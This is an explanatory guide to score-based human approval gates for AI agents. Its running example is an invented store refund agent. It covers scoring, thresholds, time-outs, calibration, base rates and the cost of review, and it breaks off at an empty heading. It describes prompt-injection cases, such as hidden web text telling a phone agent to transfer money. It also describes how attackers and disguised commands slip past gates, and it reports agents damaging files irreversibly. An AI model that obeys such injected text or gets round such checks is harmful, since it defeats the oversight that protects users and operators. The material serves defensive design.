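# Human approval of AI agent requests and outputs based on automated trust scores

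## What is a score-based approval gate, and how does a request pass through it?

Organisations that let AI agents act on their behalf can control them with a score-based approval gate. Software scores each of the agent's inputs, planned actions or finished outputs for trustworthiness or risk. Items with good scores pass, and doubtful ones wait at the gate until a person approves or rejects them. Sorting by score lets a small staff supervise an agent that handles too many items for people to read them all.

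An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using tools such as email, databases or payment systems, whereas a plain chatbot only writes text. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists examples such as querying a transaction database, updating customer records, sending messages and handing a service ticket to a human. Most current agents consist of a language model and an ordinary program around it. The model writes a tool call, which contains the name of a tool and the values to use with it, such as "refund", an order number and an amount. The program reads the tool call and runs the tool. A gate acts after the model writes the tool call and before the program runs the tool, when the action exists only as data.

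In this invented example, an online household goods store uses an agent to answer customers, pay refunds and change account records. The agent receives 10,000 requests a day. A request is a message that reaches the agent, a proposed action is a tool call that the program has not yet run, and an output is a finished result, here mostly the reply to the customer. The agent can do harm by misreading an honest customer or obeying a dishonest one. It can also be misled by prompt injection, which is text written to make a language model depart from its developer's instructions. Such text may be in an email or web page that the agent reads while working.

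Human approval of agent actions is already common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that in 15 of them users approve or reject individual steps during a run. It found no product that screened those approvals by risk, but its sample either missed such products or is now out of date. T-Systems, the IT-services arm of Deutsche Telekom, documents a platform that scores every tool call, and *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewing model that OpenAI released in April 2026 for its coding agent, Codex.

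### The parts of a gate

The scorer is the program that gives each item a trust or risk score. It may consist of rules, a statistical model or a second language model. A high trust score means the item is probably safe, while a high risk score means it is probably harmful. A threshold is the score at which an item is handled differently, for example sent to human review instead of released automatically. Escalation means sending an item to a person, and escalated items wait in a queue. The reviewer who decides on them may be an administrator, a security analyst, a specialist or the user who gave the agent its task. A log records the decisions.

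Fixed rules normally come before the score. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that a rule may forbid the agent to send personal data outside the company without explicit approval, and that no score can lift that ban. The score only determines whether an otherwise permitted action needs an extra approval or closer logging. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) applies rules that deny first, then rules that allow, and sends whatever remains to a person. A scored gate uses the score on those remaining requests. The household-goods company might forbid any refund larger than the original payment, let the agent look up delivery dates freely, and use the score for all other refunds.

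### One refund, step by step

A customer writes that her coffee machine arrived with a cracked tank and asks for her $180 back. Software scores the message and finds nothing suspicious. The agent looks up the order, confirms that the return period is still open, and writes a tool call that would refund $180 to the card on file. Instead of running the call immediately, the program passes it to the scorer, which returns a risk score of 55, perhaps because the sum is high and this is the customer's third refund in two months.

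The thresholds determine what happens next. Under the bands in T-Systems' *Approvals & HITL* ("human in the loop"), a call that scores from 0 to 39 runs without review, and any call with a higher score, including the refund, waits for a person. OpenAI's developer guide, *Guardrails and human review*, explains how a call is paused. The program records an interruption instead of running the tool and saves the state of the run. When a decision arrives, which may be hours later, the same run continues from the saved state.

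The reviewer finds the refund in a queue. On T-Systems' platform, the entry shows the agent, the tool and its arguments, the risk score, the type of impact (financial, in this case) and a countdown to a deadline. If the reviewer approves, the held call runs as written. If she refuses, the call never runs, and the agent is told of the refusal and normally explains it to the customer. She can also edit the call, for instance by cutting the refund to $90 because the customer wants to keep the machine. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the documentation for a widely used agent-building toolkit, advises reviewers to keep such edits small, since a large change may lead the model to rethink its approach and run the tool more than once, which could mean paying a refund twice. A decision that goes against the score or its recommendation, such as approving a refund that scored 85, is called an override.

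Finally, the log records who decided, when and why. The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* calls for the same entries so that an organisation can account for its oversight later.

Fin, a customer-service agent already on the market, handles the same case with a cruder gate. If the agent confirms the damage and the refund is below a set limit ($100 in the documentation's example), it issues the refund automatically. It passes larger refunds to a human colleague with the full context. A money limit is easy to explain, and clever wording can't change it. But anyone who learns the limit can keep their requests below it, and a score that includes the customer's history might catch this.

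### When nobody answers

Requests can wait a long time when reviewers are away or queues grow. In LangChain's toolkit, an unanswered request stays pending. AWS considers approval without a time-out a design error, because agents stall indefinitely whenever reviewers are away. A deadline prevents this, but someone has to decide in advance what the program does when the deadline passes.

T-Systems lets the customer choose whether an unanswered request is automatically refused, which it labels the safe default, or escalated to a more senior group. In its advice on cybersecurity work, OpenAI tells developers to "fail closed", meaning to treat a missing answer as a no. *Recursive Governance* (2026) instead describes a "human-on-the-loop" arrangement in which the action goes ahead after the time-out unless somebody steps in.

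If no reviewer responds within a day, the gate should not release the $180 refund. It held the payment because the score was doubtful, and waiting adds no evidence that the request is sound. The company can still pay an honest customer later, but it may not recover money sent to a thief. Releasing requests after a time-out would also let an attacker flood the gate with doubtful requests until reviewers fell behind and his own went through. Refusal does hurt honest customers, however, and some actions should not wait for a reviewer, such as freezing an account that a thief is emptying. A sensible rule is to default to whichever outcome the company can reverse more easily, which usually means withholding a payment but applying a temporary freeze.

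Before the default applies, the program can send the request to another person. In the expense-approval example in *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, the program sends a reminder after 4 hours, passes the request to a manager after 24 hours, and stops waiting after seven days. The guide's sample log accepts only "approved" or "rejected" and requires the name of the person who decided, so it has no entry for a time-out. A company that copies the sample unchanged will either fail to record time-outs or record them as refusals that nobody made, and will then misjudge how much its reviewers actually decide.

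### Before, during and after

The refund could have met a gate at three points, and they differ in what anyone can know there.

The input gate runs before the agent starts, so it can check only the text of the request and its source. An honest customer and a fraudster may describe the cracked tank in identical words. Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection* describes a similar difficulty with attacks on the model, where a harmless creative-writing request may look like an injection attempt. The input gate is useful for stopping obvious abuse early, and OpenAI recommends a blocking check there when starting the agent would be too expensive or risky. The gate cannot check anything the agent reads later, such as a supplier's email with hidden instructions.

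At the action gate, the agent's intention has become a concrete call with a tool, an account and a sum, so a reviewer or a program can compare its exact effect with the order record. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists sensitive data, an irreversible operation and confidence below a threshold as typical signals for halting at this point. The check has to sit outside the agent. AWS warns against relying on the agent's own judgement of whether a tool call is appropriate, and OpenAI tells developers to put the validation next to the tool that causes the effect, because its general input and output checks do not cover every agent in a chain. Because this gate checks each call separately, it can miss fraud that shows only across a series, such as forty refunds of $90 that may each look reasonable.

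An output gate holds the finished result, which software can check against its sources. Amazon's "contextual grounding" check scores how far an answer rests on reference material, and AWS blocks an answer that scores below the chosen threshold. The check requires both a reference source and the user's question, according to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*. In the example, such a check could catch a reply that promises the money within two days when the company's policy allows ten, but it could not recall the refund already sent. The output gate may be the important one for agents that produce reports or letters, but for an agent that moves money, the human reviewer belongs mainly at the action gate.

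### How current products set their bands

T-Systems divides risk into three bands. Other products use bands to score different things, so their numbers are not comparable. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* describes fraud scoring for payments, an older practice similar to the agent gate. *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog, presents open-source software that scores the agent rather than each request, and the agent's score determines what it is allowed to do.

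| Product | Object of the score | Direction | Bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Systems | a tool call | high = risky | 0–39 runs; 40–69 waits for review; 70–100 waits, with high priority |
| Cloudflare | an incoming prompt | low = likely attack | 1–19 high, 20–49 moderate, 50–99 low likelihood of injection |
| Stripe | a payment | high = risky | from 65 elevated, allowed by default; from 75 high, blocked by default |
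| mosiddi | the agent | high = trusted | below 400 read-only; from 400, 700 and 900 (of 1,000) growing powers |

A score of 30 means "run it" on T-Systems' platform and "possible attack" on Cloudflare's, so a reviewer who works with both has to remember which way each scale runs. Companies also handle mid-range scores differently. T-Systems stops the action until somebody decides. Stripe lets an elevated-risk payment through and, on some plans, queues it for review afterwards, which is tolerable for a business that can refund the buyer. At the top of the scale, Stripe blocks the payment automatically, while T-Systems still leaves the refusal to a person.

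These thresholds are choices rather than natural boundaries. T-Systems' guide doesn't explain why it uses 40 and 70, and the Microsoft toolkit lets each organisation set its own. Cloudflare suggests finding the threshold by trial. An organisation records the prompts a rule would catch at a score below 40 and reads them, then lowers the threshold if too many are harmless or raises it if attacks slip through. Changing the threshold trades misses, where a harmful item passes, against false alarms, where the gate flags or refuses a harmless one.

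An approval gate also needs a rule for missing scores. Cloudflare sets *cf.llm.prompt.injection_score* to 100 for requests it did not score. Low scores indicate danger, so a rule that blocks everything below 20 lets unscored requests through. In Stripe's example of a payment whose evaluation failed, the payment is likewise authorised. For an agent with access to refunds, the cautious choice is to hold any item without a score.

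### The pause and the judgement

The toolkits companies use to build agents mostly provide a way to pause and resume an agent, and leave the builder to choose which actions to pause. In LangChain, the builder lists the tools that need approval and can add a condition on their arguments. Under GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, administrators set each tool to always allow, always ask or always deny, without using a score. OpenAI's sample code pauses a request to cancel an order, prints its name and approves it in the next line, leaving the developer to add the step where a person decides.

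LangChain's toolkit checks the builder's condition for requiring approval twice, once before the pause and again when the run resumes. If the second check finds that the call needs no approval, the tool runs and the program ignores the reviewer's answer, even a refusal. A fixed condition such as "more than $100" gives the same result both times, but a language model's score may change. The refund that scored 41 in the morning could score 38 after the reviewer has refused it, and the money would go out because the refund no longer needed approval. The builder should therefore store the first score and reuse it.

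Even a gate without such faults depends on its human reviewer, and reviewers have two recurring weaknesses. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated judgement, or to rely on the absence of a warning, despite contrary evidence. Approval fatigue is the loss of care that comes from answering many approval requests. Trębacz and colleagues show how fatigue can arise, using illustrative figures for OpenAI's internal use of Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 720 went beyond what the agent may do freely, and each would have interrupted a user under manual approval. The reviewing model approved 713 of them and denied 7. If the model judged correctly, a person in its place would have approved about a hundred requests for every refusal. The shares will differ for a refund agent, but the company that receives 10,000 requests a day must also settle who should decide the held cases and what information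 they should use.

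## How is the score made, and what does the number mean?

Most scores combine several signals from quite different programs, and the formula that combines them can matter as much as the signals. The evidence on current scorers also suggests that few of their scores work as probabilities. A reviewer who read the example $180 refund's score of 55 as a 55% chance of fraud would therefore almost certainly be wrong.

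### Five kinds of signal

A fixed rule, such as the ban on refunds larger than the original payment or a check for whether the customer has changed her card since the purchase, gives the same answer every time. *Agentic-ZTA* (Roy, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) compared rules with a team of language-model agents on 160 invented access requests to a simulated military network. The rules judged every request correctly, and the agents judged 95% correctly. The rules took less than a millisecond per request, while the agents took 45 seconds, or 134 seconds for a fuller check. The test probably favored the rules, because the researchers had built the bad requests out of listed faults, such as failed login checks and outdated software. Still, a rule is hard to improve on when somebody can write the condition down in advance.

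Rules miss dangers that nobody wrote a rule for. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes an open-source gate with 170 such rules for agents that run computer commands. The rules can't detect a malicious software package whose name is a near-copy of a popular one, since that takes a list of genuine names. They also can't distinguish uploading a harmless file from uploading a customer database. An attacker can also disguise a forbidden command so that its text no longer matches the rule, so AgentTrust first rewrites disguised commands into plain form. On a test set with many disguised commands, the share of dangerous commands that got through rose from 6.4% to 15.7% when Yang switched that step off.

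A rule can also match harmless text. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a scoring system in which one match with a known injection phrase blocks a tool call and lowers the agent's trust score. If a customer pastes in a scam email containing such a phrase to ask whether it is genuine, and the agent copies her message into a support ticket, the rule could block the ticket and lower the agent's score for a legitimate action.

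A trained classifier learns to tell harmful items from harmless ones using labelled examples, so it can catch wording that no rule lists. For text, the usual tool is a guard model, a language model trained to sort messages into safe and unsafe. It reads the conversation and predicts a single word, and the probability it gives to "unsafe" is the score. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Reconstructed* that this training encourages shortcuts, because the model can rely on any feature that separates the two groups of examples. They fed prompts to guard models a little at a time and tracked the score. In their example, the phrase "credit card details" dominated the result, and moving it within the sentence could reverse the verdict. In a shop, this fault could affect honest customers, who often mention their cards. A classifier that reads only text also can't check whether a customer's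 story is true.

The third source is a general-purpose language model working as a judge. It needs no training for the task. The designer writes instructions, and the model returns a rating. Yang's judge rates each action on data exposure, effect on the system, use of passwords and keys, reach beyond the task, and reversibility. A judge can read the whole conversation and detect, for instance, that the customer's complaint doesn't fit the product she ordered. But it may lack information about local practice. The judge in Yang's tests, the open model DeepSeek-V3, tended to escalate routine but unusual commands, such as copying files to a test server. It also took more than a second per action, against about two milliseconds for the rules. A judge may rate the same action differently on another day, and the text it reads can mislead it. Fleming, Kundu and Kompella (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware,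 Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model*, propose such a judge for company systems and warn that attackers may write requests to manipulate its risk estimate.

Clever wording has less effect on a signal based on where the data came from. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent security, gives the most trust to the developer's instructions and to logged-in users, less to documents the agent retrieves (with a company's own files above the open internet), and the least to unverified material from third parties. But a trusted source can still cause harm. A thief who has stolen a customer's password counts as a logged-in user. In one of the survey's examples, a phone owner tells an agent to buy tickets in a flash sale. The source of the instruction is fully trusted, but the agent taps the screen every 50 milliseconds, so the apps treat it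 as a bot and freeze the account.

The last source is the agent's record. AWS scores each agent from 0 to 100 over its latest 50 actions and grants it wider powers as the score rises. New agents may only read and list data, while those in the top tier act freely and people audit them afterwards. Such a record can reveal an agent that is getting worse, but it is poor at detecting rare failures. If an agent goes wrong in 2 of every 1,000 actions, about 90% of 50-action runs will contain no failures. At 10,000 requests a day, the store's agent completes 50 actions in about seven minutes. The record may also be out of date, since a new prompt or model update can change the agent's behaviour overnight.

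AWS also adds human reviewers' decisions to the record. If they reject 30% of an agent's proposals, its safety score can't exceed 70. This is sensible as long as reviewers judge each proposal, but if they approved everything out of fatigue, the cap would disappear and the agent would look safer.

A record of a session can reveal patterns that checks of single actions miss, such as the forty $90 refunds in the previous section. AgentTrust looks for seven known sequences, such as reading a secret file, encoding it and sending it out. This tracker made no difference to accuracy in Yang's tests, but every test scenario was a single action, so the tests could not have shown its value.

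### Joining the signals

Suppose five checks each give a refund a trust value between 0 and 1. In one case, four checks return 0.95 and the fifth returns 0.10 because the customer changed her card an hour ago. In another, all five return 0.70, which indicates a minor concern on every check but no serious one.

| Way of joining the values | One bad signal | Five slight doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Worst value only | 0.10 | 0.70 |
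| Product | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Plain average | 0.78 | 0.70 |

Averaging the values makes the refund to a brand-new card look safer than the other refund. Taking the worst value flags the new-card refund but rates the other as only mildly doubtful. Multiplying the values gives both refunds low trust scores.

Fleming and colleagues give a task the highest risk rating among the tools it uses. Each tool has a fixed rating out of 10 that reflects its importance to the business. In their example, an agent wants to isolate a compromised database by changing a firewall (9.5) and restoring a backup (7.0). The task scores 9.5, above the threshold of 8.0, so it goes to a security officer. An average would have given 8.25, and adding a harmless tool rated 2 would have lowered it to about 6.2, below the threshold.

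The design records the judge's uncertainty as a separate number. The system can estimate it by giving the same request to the judge several times, or to several judges, and measuring how much the answers differ. Here it is 0.75, above the limit of 0.6, so the task would go to a person even if the tools were harmless. A routine task that reads sales leads (3.0) and posts a count to a chat channel (2.0), with an uncertainty of 0.10, runs without review.

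Because the score is a maximum, small risks never add up, so forty refunds that each rate 3 still score 3 together. The maximum also overstates the danger of ordinary work with a powerful tool, since a trivial firewall change scores the same 9.5 as a reckless one. How much this matters in practice is unknown. Fleming and colleagues present a design with two worked cases and no measurements, and they leave the reliability of the uncertainty estimate to future work.

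Shi and colleagues calculate the score by multiplying the trust in the agent's information by the trust in its intended action, then dividing by the risk of that action. The risk is the highest of three ratings, for the sensitivity of the data, the difficulty of undoing the action and the extent of its effects. In their example, a web advertisement contains hidden text that tells a phone agent to transfer money. The phone reads the text with a confidence of 0.9, but the text gets 0.1 for origin because it comes from an unverified web page, so the trust in the information is 0.09. The trust in the action is 0.3 because the transfer has nothing to do with what the user was doing. Multiplying the two and dividing by the maximum risk of 1.0 gives 0.027, far below the required 1.5. Under the survey's bands, such a score means automatic refusal, although in the example the phone asks the user to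 confirm.

Multiplying the trust values works well against this attack but gives odd results elsewhere. Trust can't exceed 1, so an action with a risk of 1.0 can never score above 1, and a threshold of 1.5 would stop every transfer, including those the user wants. Slight doubts also compound. Five checks at 0.9 give 0.59 and ten give 0.35, so adding checks lowers the scores of honest requests even when the checks find almost nothing wrong. Dividing by risk can also hide a bad signal. If someone has rated an action's risk at only 0.01, the same untrusted instruction scores 2.7 and passes. The researchers assigned the trust and risk values in these examples themselves, so the calculations illustrate the formula but don't test it.

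AWS calculates an agent's trust score as a weighted sum of five marks: accuracy (25%), safety, consistency and compliance (20% each), and efficiency (15%). It also sets a separate minimum for safety, and an agent that drops below it immediately loses powers, whatever its total. Without this minimum, an agent with a safety mark of zero and perfect marks for everything else would total 80, within the 71–90 band that AWS calls "Trusted".

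Much therefore depends on where the floor is set, but the AWS post gives no figure. Promotion to the top tier takes a total of 96, which an otherwise perfect agent reaches with a safety mark of 80. After promotion, its safety mark could fall to 55 before its total dropped to 91, the bottom of the tier. Harmless faults can also keep an agent out of the top tier. An agent that is perfectly safe but wastes effort on retries, with an efficiency mark of zero, totals only 85.

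Roy and colleagues average the agents' scores, weighting each by the agent's stated confidence, and they too add a veto. The agents that check identity, certificates and threats can each refuse a request. In one of their cases, a drone presented a valid certificate that was already in use in another session. The certificate agent approved the request, but the identity agent vetoed it. The other five agents have no veto, so high scores from other agents can outweigh a warning from one of them. If three agents return 1.0 with a confidence of 0.95 and a fourth returns 0 with a confidence of 0.3, the average is about 0.90, enough to pass even the stricter threshold of 0.85 that the paper uses for sensitive areas.

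For the refund agent, a veto seems right for the few signals that disqualify a request on their own, such as a known stolen card, and an average is tolerable for the rest. But a veto is only as reliable as the signal behind it, and one that triggers too easily will block many legitimate refunds.

### What one more signal does

Yang measured this effect on two test sets, the first with 300 scenarios and the second with 630. AgentTrust can run on its rules alone or add the language-model judge, in which case it uses the more severe of the two verdicts. A miss is a dangerous action that the system allowed, with or without a warning.

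| System and test set | Correct verdicts | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only, 300 | 95.0% | 5.4% | 2.3% |
| Rules and judge, 300 | 88.0% | 0.8% | 9.0% |
| Rules only, 630 | 95.4% | 6.4% | 2.1% |
| Rules and judge, 630 | 90.5% | 0.3% | 4.8% |

Because the system keeps the more severe of the two verdicts, adding the judge removed most of the misses but at least doubled the false alarms. AgentTrust's headline result of 95.0% calls for caution because Yang wrote the rules, the 300 scenarios and the labels that count as correct, and no outsider has checked those labels. The larger set is a little more independent, but Yang added rules after seeing which of its scenarios the system missed and doesn't present the set as a blind test.

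AgentTrust also sorts actions into five risk levels, which matched the labels only 73.7% of the time. About half of the disagreements were between "high" and "critical", a distinction Yang considers subjective even for people. The system was much better at deciding whether to stop an action than at rating its risk, which is a reason to distrust small differences in a score.

### Why 80 is not an 80% chance

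A score is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies. Of the refund requests that a calibrated scorer rates 80% likely to be fraudulent, about 80 in every 100 will be. A score can separate good items from bad ones without being calibrated. A scorer that gave every fraudulent request 80 and every honest one 60 would separate them perfectly, but neither number would be the probability of fraud.

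Many scores were never meant as probabilities. In Fleming and colleagues' design, the firewall's 9.5 describes how much damage a mistake there could do, and counting past cases couldn't show whether it is right. AgentTrust gives each verdict a confidence from a short list of constants: 0.97 when the system recognises a dangerous sequence, 0.95 when both its pattern checks and its rules find something, 0.80 when only one of them does, and 0.60 when nothing is found. Yang chose the values so that stronger evidence gets a higher number. A confidence of 0.60 for an ordinary command therefore doesn't mean that it has a 40% chance of being harmful.

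Guard models produce probabilities, but these are unreliable. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) examined nine guard models on 12 benchmarks and found that they tended to be overconfident. Calibration was especially poor under jailbreak attacks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), where reliable scores matter most for an approval gate.

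Newer models have the same trouble to a lesser degree. Lek and colleagues report the expected calibration error, a standard measure that groups predictions into bands, takes the gap in each band between the average stated probability and the true share of harmful items, and averages the gaps, weighted by band size. Their own guard model scored 0.0875 and a rival, Qwen3Guard, scored 0.1384, so the stated probabilities were off by about 9 and 14 percentage points on average. An error of 9 points may be tolerable when half the items are harmful, but it is far larger than the true share when only a fraction of one percent are.

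A company can partly correct a miscalibrated score. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw score by a constant fitted to labelled cases, which pulls overconfident predictions toward the middle without changing the order of the items. The 2024 paper found that this helped, and that another method, contextual calibration, was useful when there were no labelled cases.

The store could also check its own records. Suppose 40 of 500 past refunds that scored about 80 turned out to be fraudulent. A score of 80 then means an 8% chance of fraud at that store, and the reviewer's screen could show 8%. The store needs to learn the outcomes of refunds the gate released as well as those it held, or it won't know how often low-scoring refunds are fraudulent.

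Even a well-calibrated scorer goes wrong when it moves to a place where harm is rarer. The guard model of Lek and colleagues shows why, because its score has an explicit formula:

s = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe)

The first term measures how well the text fits the label "unsafe", and the second how well it fits "safe". The researchers convert s into a probability by assuming that safe and unsafe items are equally common, and they trained the model on equal numbers of each. A probability of 80% then means that the text is four times as likely under "unsafe" as under "safe". If 20 of the store's 10,000 daily requests are harmful, the odds that any given request is harmful are 20 to 9,980, or 1 to 499, before anyone reads it. Text that is four times as likely under "unsafe" raises those odds to 4 to 499, a probability of about 0.8%, so a score of 80% that would be right for the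 balanced set is about a hundred times too high for the store.

### Why most flagged requests are harmless

The chance that a flagged item is harmful depends on the base rate, which is the share of harmful items in the whole stream. Suppose the store's scorer flags 90% of the 20 harmful requests and only 2% of the 9,980 harmless ones. It flags 18 harmful requests and about 200 harmless ones, so only about 8% of the flagged requests are harmful. The other 2 harmful requests go through without human review.

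In general, if p is the base rate, d the share of harmful items that the scorer flags, and f the share of harmless items that it flags, then

harmful share of flagged items = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

With p = 0.002, d = 0.9 and f = 0.02, the share of flagged requests that are harmful is 0.0018 / (0.0018 + 0.01996), or about 8.3%. Most flags are false alarms because harmless requests are so numerous. Flagging all 20 harmful requests would raise the share only to 9%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to 47%. A company that wants real cases to make up more of what its reviewers see should work on false alarms first, although that would not catch the 2 harmful requests that were missed.

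The formula also explains why a scorer can do well in a published test and poorly in use. Yang deliberately made about 55% of the actions in the larger test set dangerous, to stress the system. At that base rate, 98% of the example scorer's flags would be correct. The company can't look up its own base rate, because some fraud is never discovered. If 5 requests a day were harmful, only about 2% of flagged requests would be harmful, and if 100 were, about 31% would be.

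The error rates from AgentTrust's 300 scenarios can illustrate this, although Yang tested computer commands and a refund gate would have different rates. On the store's 10,000 requests, the rules alone would catch about 19 of the 20 harmful ones and raise about 230 false alarms. Adding the judge would catch nearly all 20 but increase false alarms to about 900. The store would stop roughly one more harmful request a day, and its reviewers would have to read about 670 more harmless ones.

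## Which requests should go to a person, and how many can one person judge?

The store's scorer flags about 218 of its 10,000 daily requests, and about 18 of these are harmful. Whether a person should read all 218 depends on what each kind of mistake costs, what a review costs and how often the reviewer errs. With some plausible figures, the store loses less by refusing them all unread.

### The cost of each decision

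A gate can allow a request, refuse it or send it to a reviewer. The expected cost of a decision is its average cost over many requests with the same risk. Suppose a harmful request that gets through costs the store $5,000, for instance because the agent changes the email address on an account and a thief then orders goods on the saved card. Refusing a harmless request costs $20 in extra service work and lost goodwill, and each review costs $4. If p is the probability that a request is harmful, the expected costs are:

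- allow: 5,000 × p
- refuse: 20 × (1 − p)
- review by someone who never errs: 4

Allowing a request costs less than a perfect review when 5,000 × p is below 4, which means the risk p is below 0.08%. Refusing it costs less than a perfect review when 20 × (1 − p) is below 4, which means the risk is above 80%. Between 0.08% and 80%, a perfect review costs the least.

Without a reviewer, the store would start refusing requests at the risk p where 5,000 × p equals 20 × (1 − p), which is 20 / 5,020, or about 0.4%. At that risk, 250 of every 251 refused requests are honest, and wrongly refusing those 250 at $20 each costs $5,000, the same as allowing the one dishonest request.

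### Reviewers who make mistakes

Now suppose the reviewer approves 20% of the harmful requests she sees and refuses 5% of the harmless ones. Her mistakes add to the price of the review:

4 + p × 0.2 × 5,000 + (1 − p) × 0.05 × 20 = 5 + 999 × p

Allowing the request costs the same as this review when 5,000 × p = 5 + 999 × p, so p = 5 / 4,001, or about 0.125%. Refusing it costs the same as the review when 20 − 20 × p = 5 + 999 × p, so p = 15 / 1,019, or about 1.5%. Her review is worth using only when p is between those two values.

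The lower limit has barely moved, but the upper one has dropped from 80% to 1.5%. Each additional percentage point of risk adds about $10 to the cost of her review, because she approves one harmful request in five and each of those costs $5,000. It takes 20 cents off the cost of refusing, because slightly fewer of the refused customers are honest. At a risk of 5%, refusing costs $19 and reviewing costs $55, of which $50 is the expected loss from harmful requests that she approves. Above the upper limit, the store already has enough reason to refuse, and a review mostly adds a chance that a harmful request will be approved.

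For other figures, let H be the loss from a harmful item, R the cost of a wrongful refusal, V the price of a review, m the share of harmful items the reviewer misses and f the share of harmless ones she refuses. She is worth using between these risks:

lower limit = (V + f × R) / ((1 − m) × H + f × R)

upper limit = ((1 − f) × R − V) / (m × H + (1 − f) × R)

Given the store's costs, the band depends mainly on the miss rate. Every reviewer below except the perfect one wrongly refuses 5% of harmless requests.

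| Harmful requests the reviewer misses | Worth using from | Up to |
|---|---|---|
| None (and no wrongful refusals) | 0.08% | 80% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 2.9% |
| 20% | 0.125% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 0.20% | 0.60% |
| 75% | at no risk | at no risk |

The store's flagged requests carry an average risk of 8.3%, far above the band where it makes sense to use a reviewer who misses 20% of harmful requests. Refusing all 218 costs about $4,000 a day because 200 honest customers are wrongly refused. Reviewing them costs about $19,000 a day, made up of $872 for the reviews, $200 for ten wrongful refusals and $18,000 for the 3.6 harmful requests that get through on average.

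That comparison depends on the assumed $20 cost of a wrongful refusal. If a wrongful refusal costs the store about $100, the two options cost the same, and a customer who never returns may well cost more than that. The comparison also depends on the possible loss, and the $180 refund for the cracked coffee machine can't cost the store $5,000. With a loss of $180, the same reviewer is worth using when the risk is between about 3.4% and 27%, so the flagged requests would go to her. The thresholds should therefore depend on the sum at stake. If refunds and account changes share one pair of thresholds, those thresholds will be wrong for at least one of them.

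The rule also works only if the scores are well calibrated. The band for a $5,000 loss is less than 1.5 percentage points wide, far narrower than the average error of either guard model that Lek and colleagues compared.

When the band contains more requests than the staff can read, a gate that can refuse on its own should send reviewers the requests for which allowing and refusing are closest in cost, rather than automatically starting with the most dangerous. At a risk of 0.4%, allowing and refusing each cost about $20 and a review costs $9, so the review saves $11. At 1.4%, a review saves less than a dollar because refusing is nearly as good. T-Systems gives its highest-scoring calls priority, which makes sense on a platform that leaves every refusal to a person.

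### Actions that nobody can undo

H, the cost of a harmful request, depends on whether the action can be undone. If the store can undo a wrong action for $50, H is $50, and the reviewer who misses 20% is worth using only when the risk is 12% or more. Many actions can then go ahead without review even when the scorer rates them as fairly risky.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) looked at how often the harm coding agents cause is permanent, using 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Where the reports made clear whether the user could recover, 40% of the cases were unrecoverable, 31% were easy to repair and 29% took substantial work. People post about disasters more readily than about small repairs, so the 40% probably overstates the share of all mistakes that are unrecoverable.

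The researchers' remedy is YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user reviews them together at the end and commits or discards them. It interrupts the work to ask the user only about accesses that can't be undone, such as reading a secret key. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other 3, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. In 112 routine tasks, the system asked users fewer questions than the ordinary set-up did, and the agents succeeded just as often. The store could similarly queue refunds as pending and pay them out once a day, but this only moves the human check to the end of the day, and it helps only if somebody reads the list.

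Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes which actions of a commercial coding agent are checked. Tools that can only read or search run without a check. So do edits inside the user's project folder, because version control keeps earlier copies of files and lets the user review the edits later. A model checks everything else, including commands and web requests.

In long tasks, the timing of the check also matters. If each of 30 steps has a 2% chance of going wrong, only about 55% of runs finish without an error, and an early error may spoil all the later steps. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise agents. They repeatedly saw people check the result, read through the history from the beginning to find the error, correct it and have the agent redo the rest. They built a model that places checkpoints to minimise the expected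 total time for this routine. In a test with 48 participants, 39 preferred the checkpoints to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time.

Zhou and colleagues counted only time, and their participants could repair every mistake. Their checkpoint spacing therefore suits work such as planning a trip or filling in a spreadsheet. When a task ends with a payment, the important checkpoint is just before the money is sent, however many steps came before it.

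### Disagreement, and an agent that keeps trying

Disagreement between two scorers is a plausible reason to ask a person about a request. Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, tried this on simulated mobile-money payments. A conventional classifier scored each payment from 0 to 1. For payments with middling scores, a language-model agent gathered more evidence, including the classifier's score, and gave its own verdict with a written explanation. The test used 60 of these cases, half of them fraudulent.

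The classifier alone judged 43 of the 60 cases correctly, and the agent got 39 right. They disagreed on eight cases, and the agent was right in two of them. Sharma then wrote a rule that sends a case to a person when the two disagree and the classifier's score is at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. The rule escalated two cases, and the agent was wrong on both.

Sharma wrote the rule after studying these same 60 cases and calls the result exploratory. The rule left 19 of the agent's 21 errors uncorrected. The classifier had made the same mistake in 15 of those, so no rule based on disagreement could have found them. Two scorers that look at the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes. Disagreement is worth using as an extra reason to escalate, but agreement is weak evidence that a payment is safe.

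The agent in this test could also have asked for a human decision, but it never did in any of the 60 cases. This is another reason to keep the escalation rule outside the agent, as Claude Code's auto mode does. When its checking model refuses an action, the agent may look for a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, the program stops the agent and hands over to the user. Repeated refusals may mean that the agent is following an attacker's instructions or has misunderstood its task, and a person can find out which. The store could likewise send a customer's conversation to its staff after a third refused refund.

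### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

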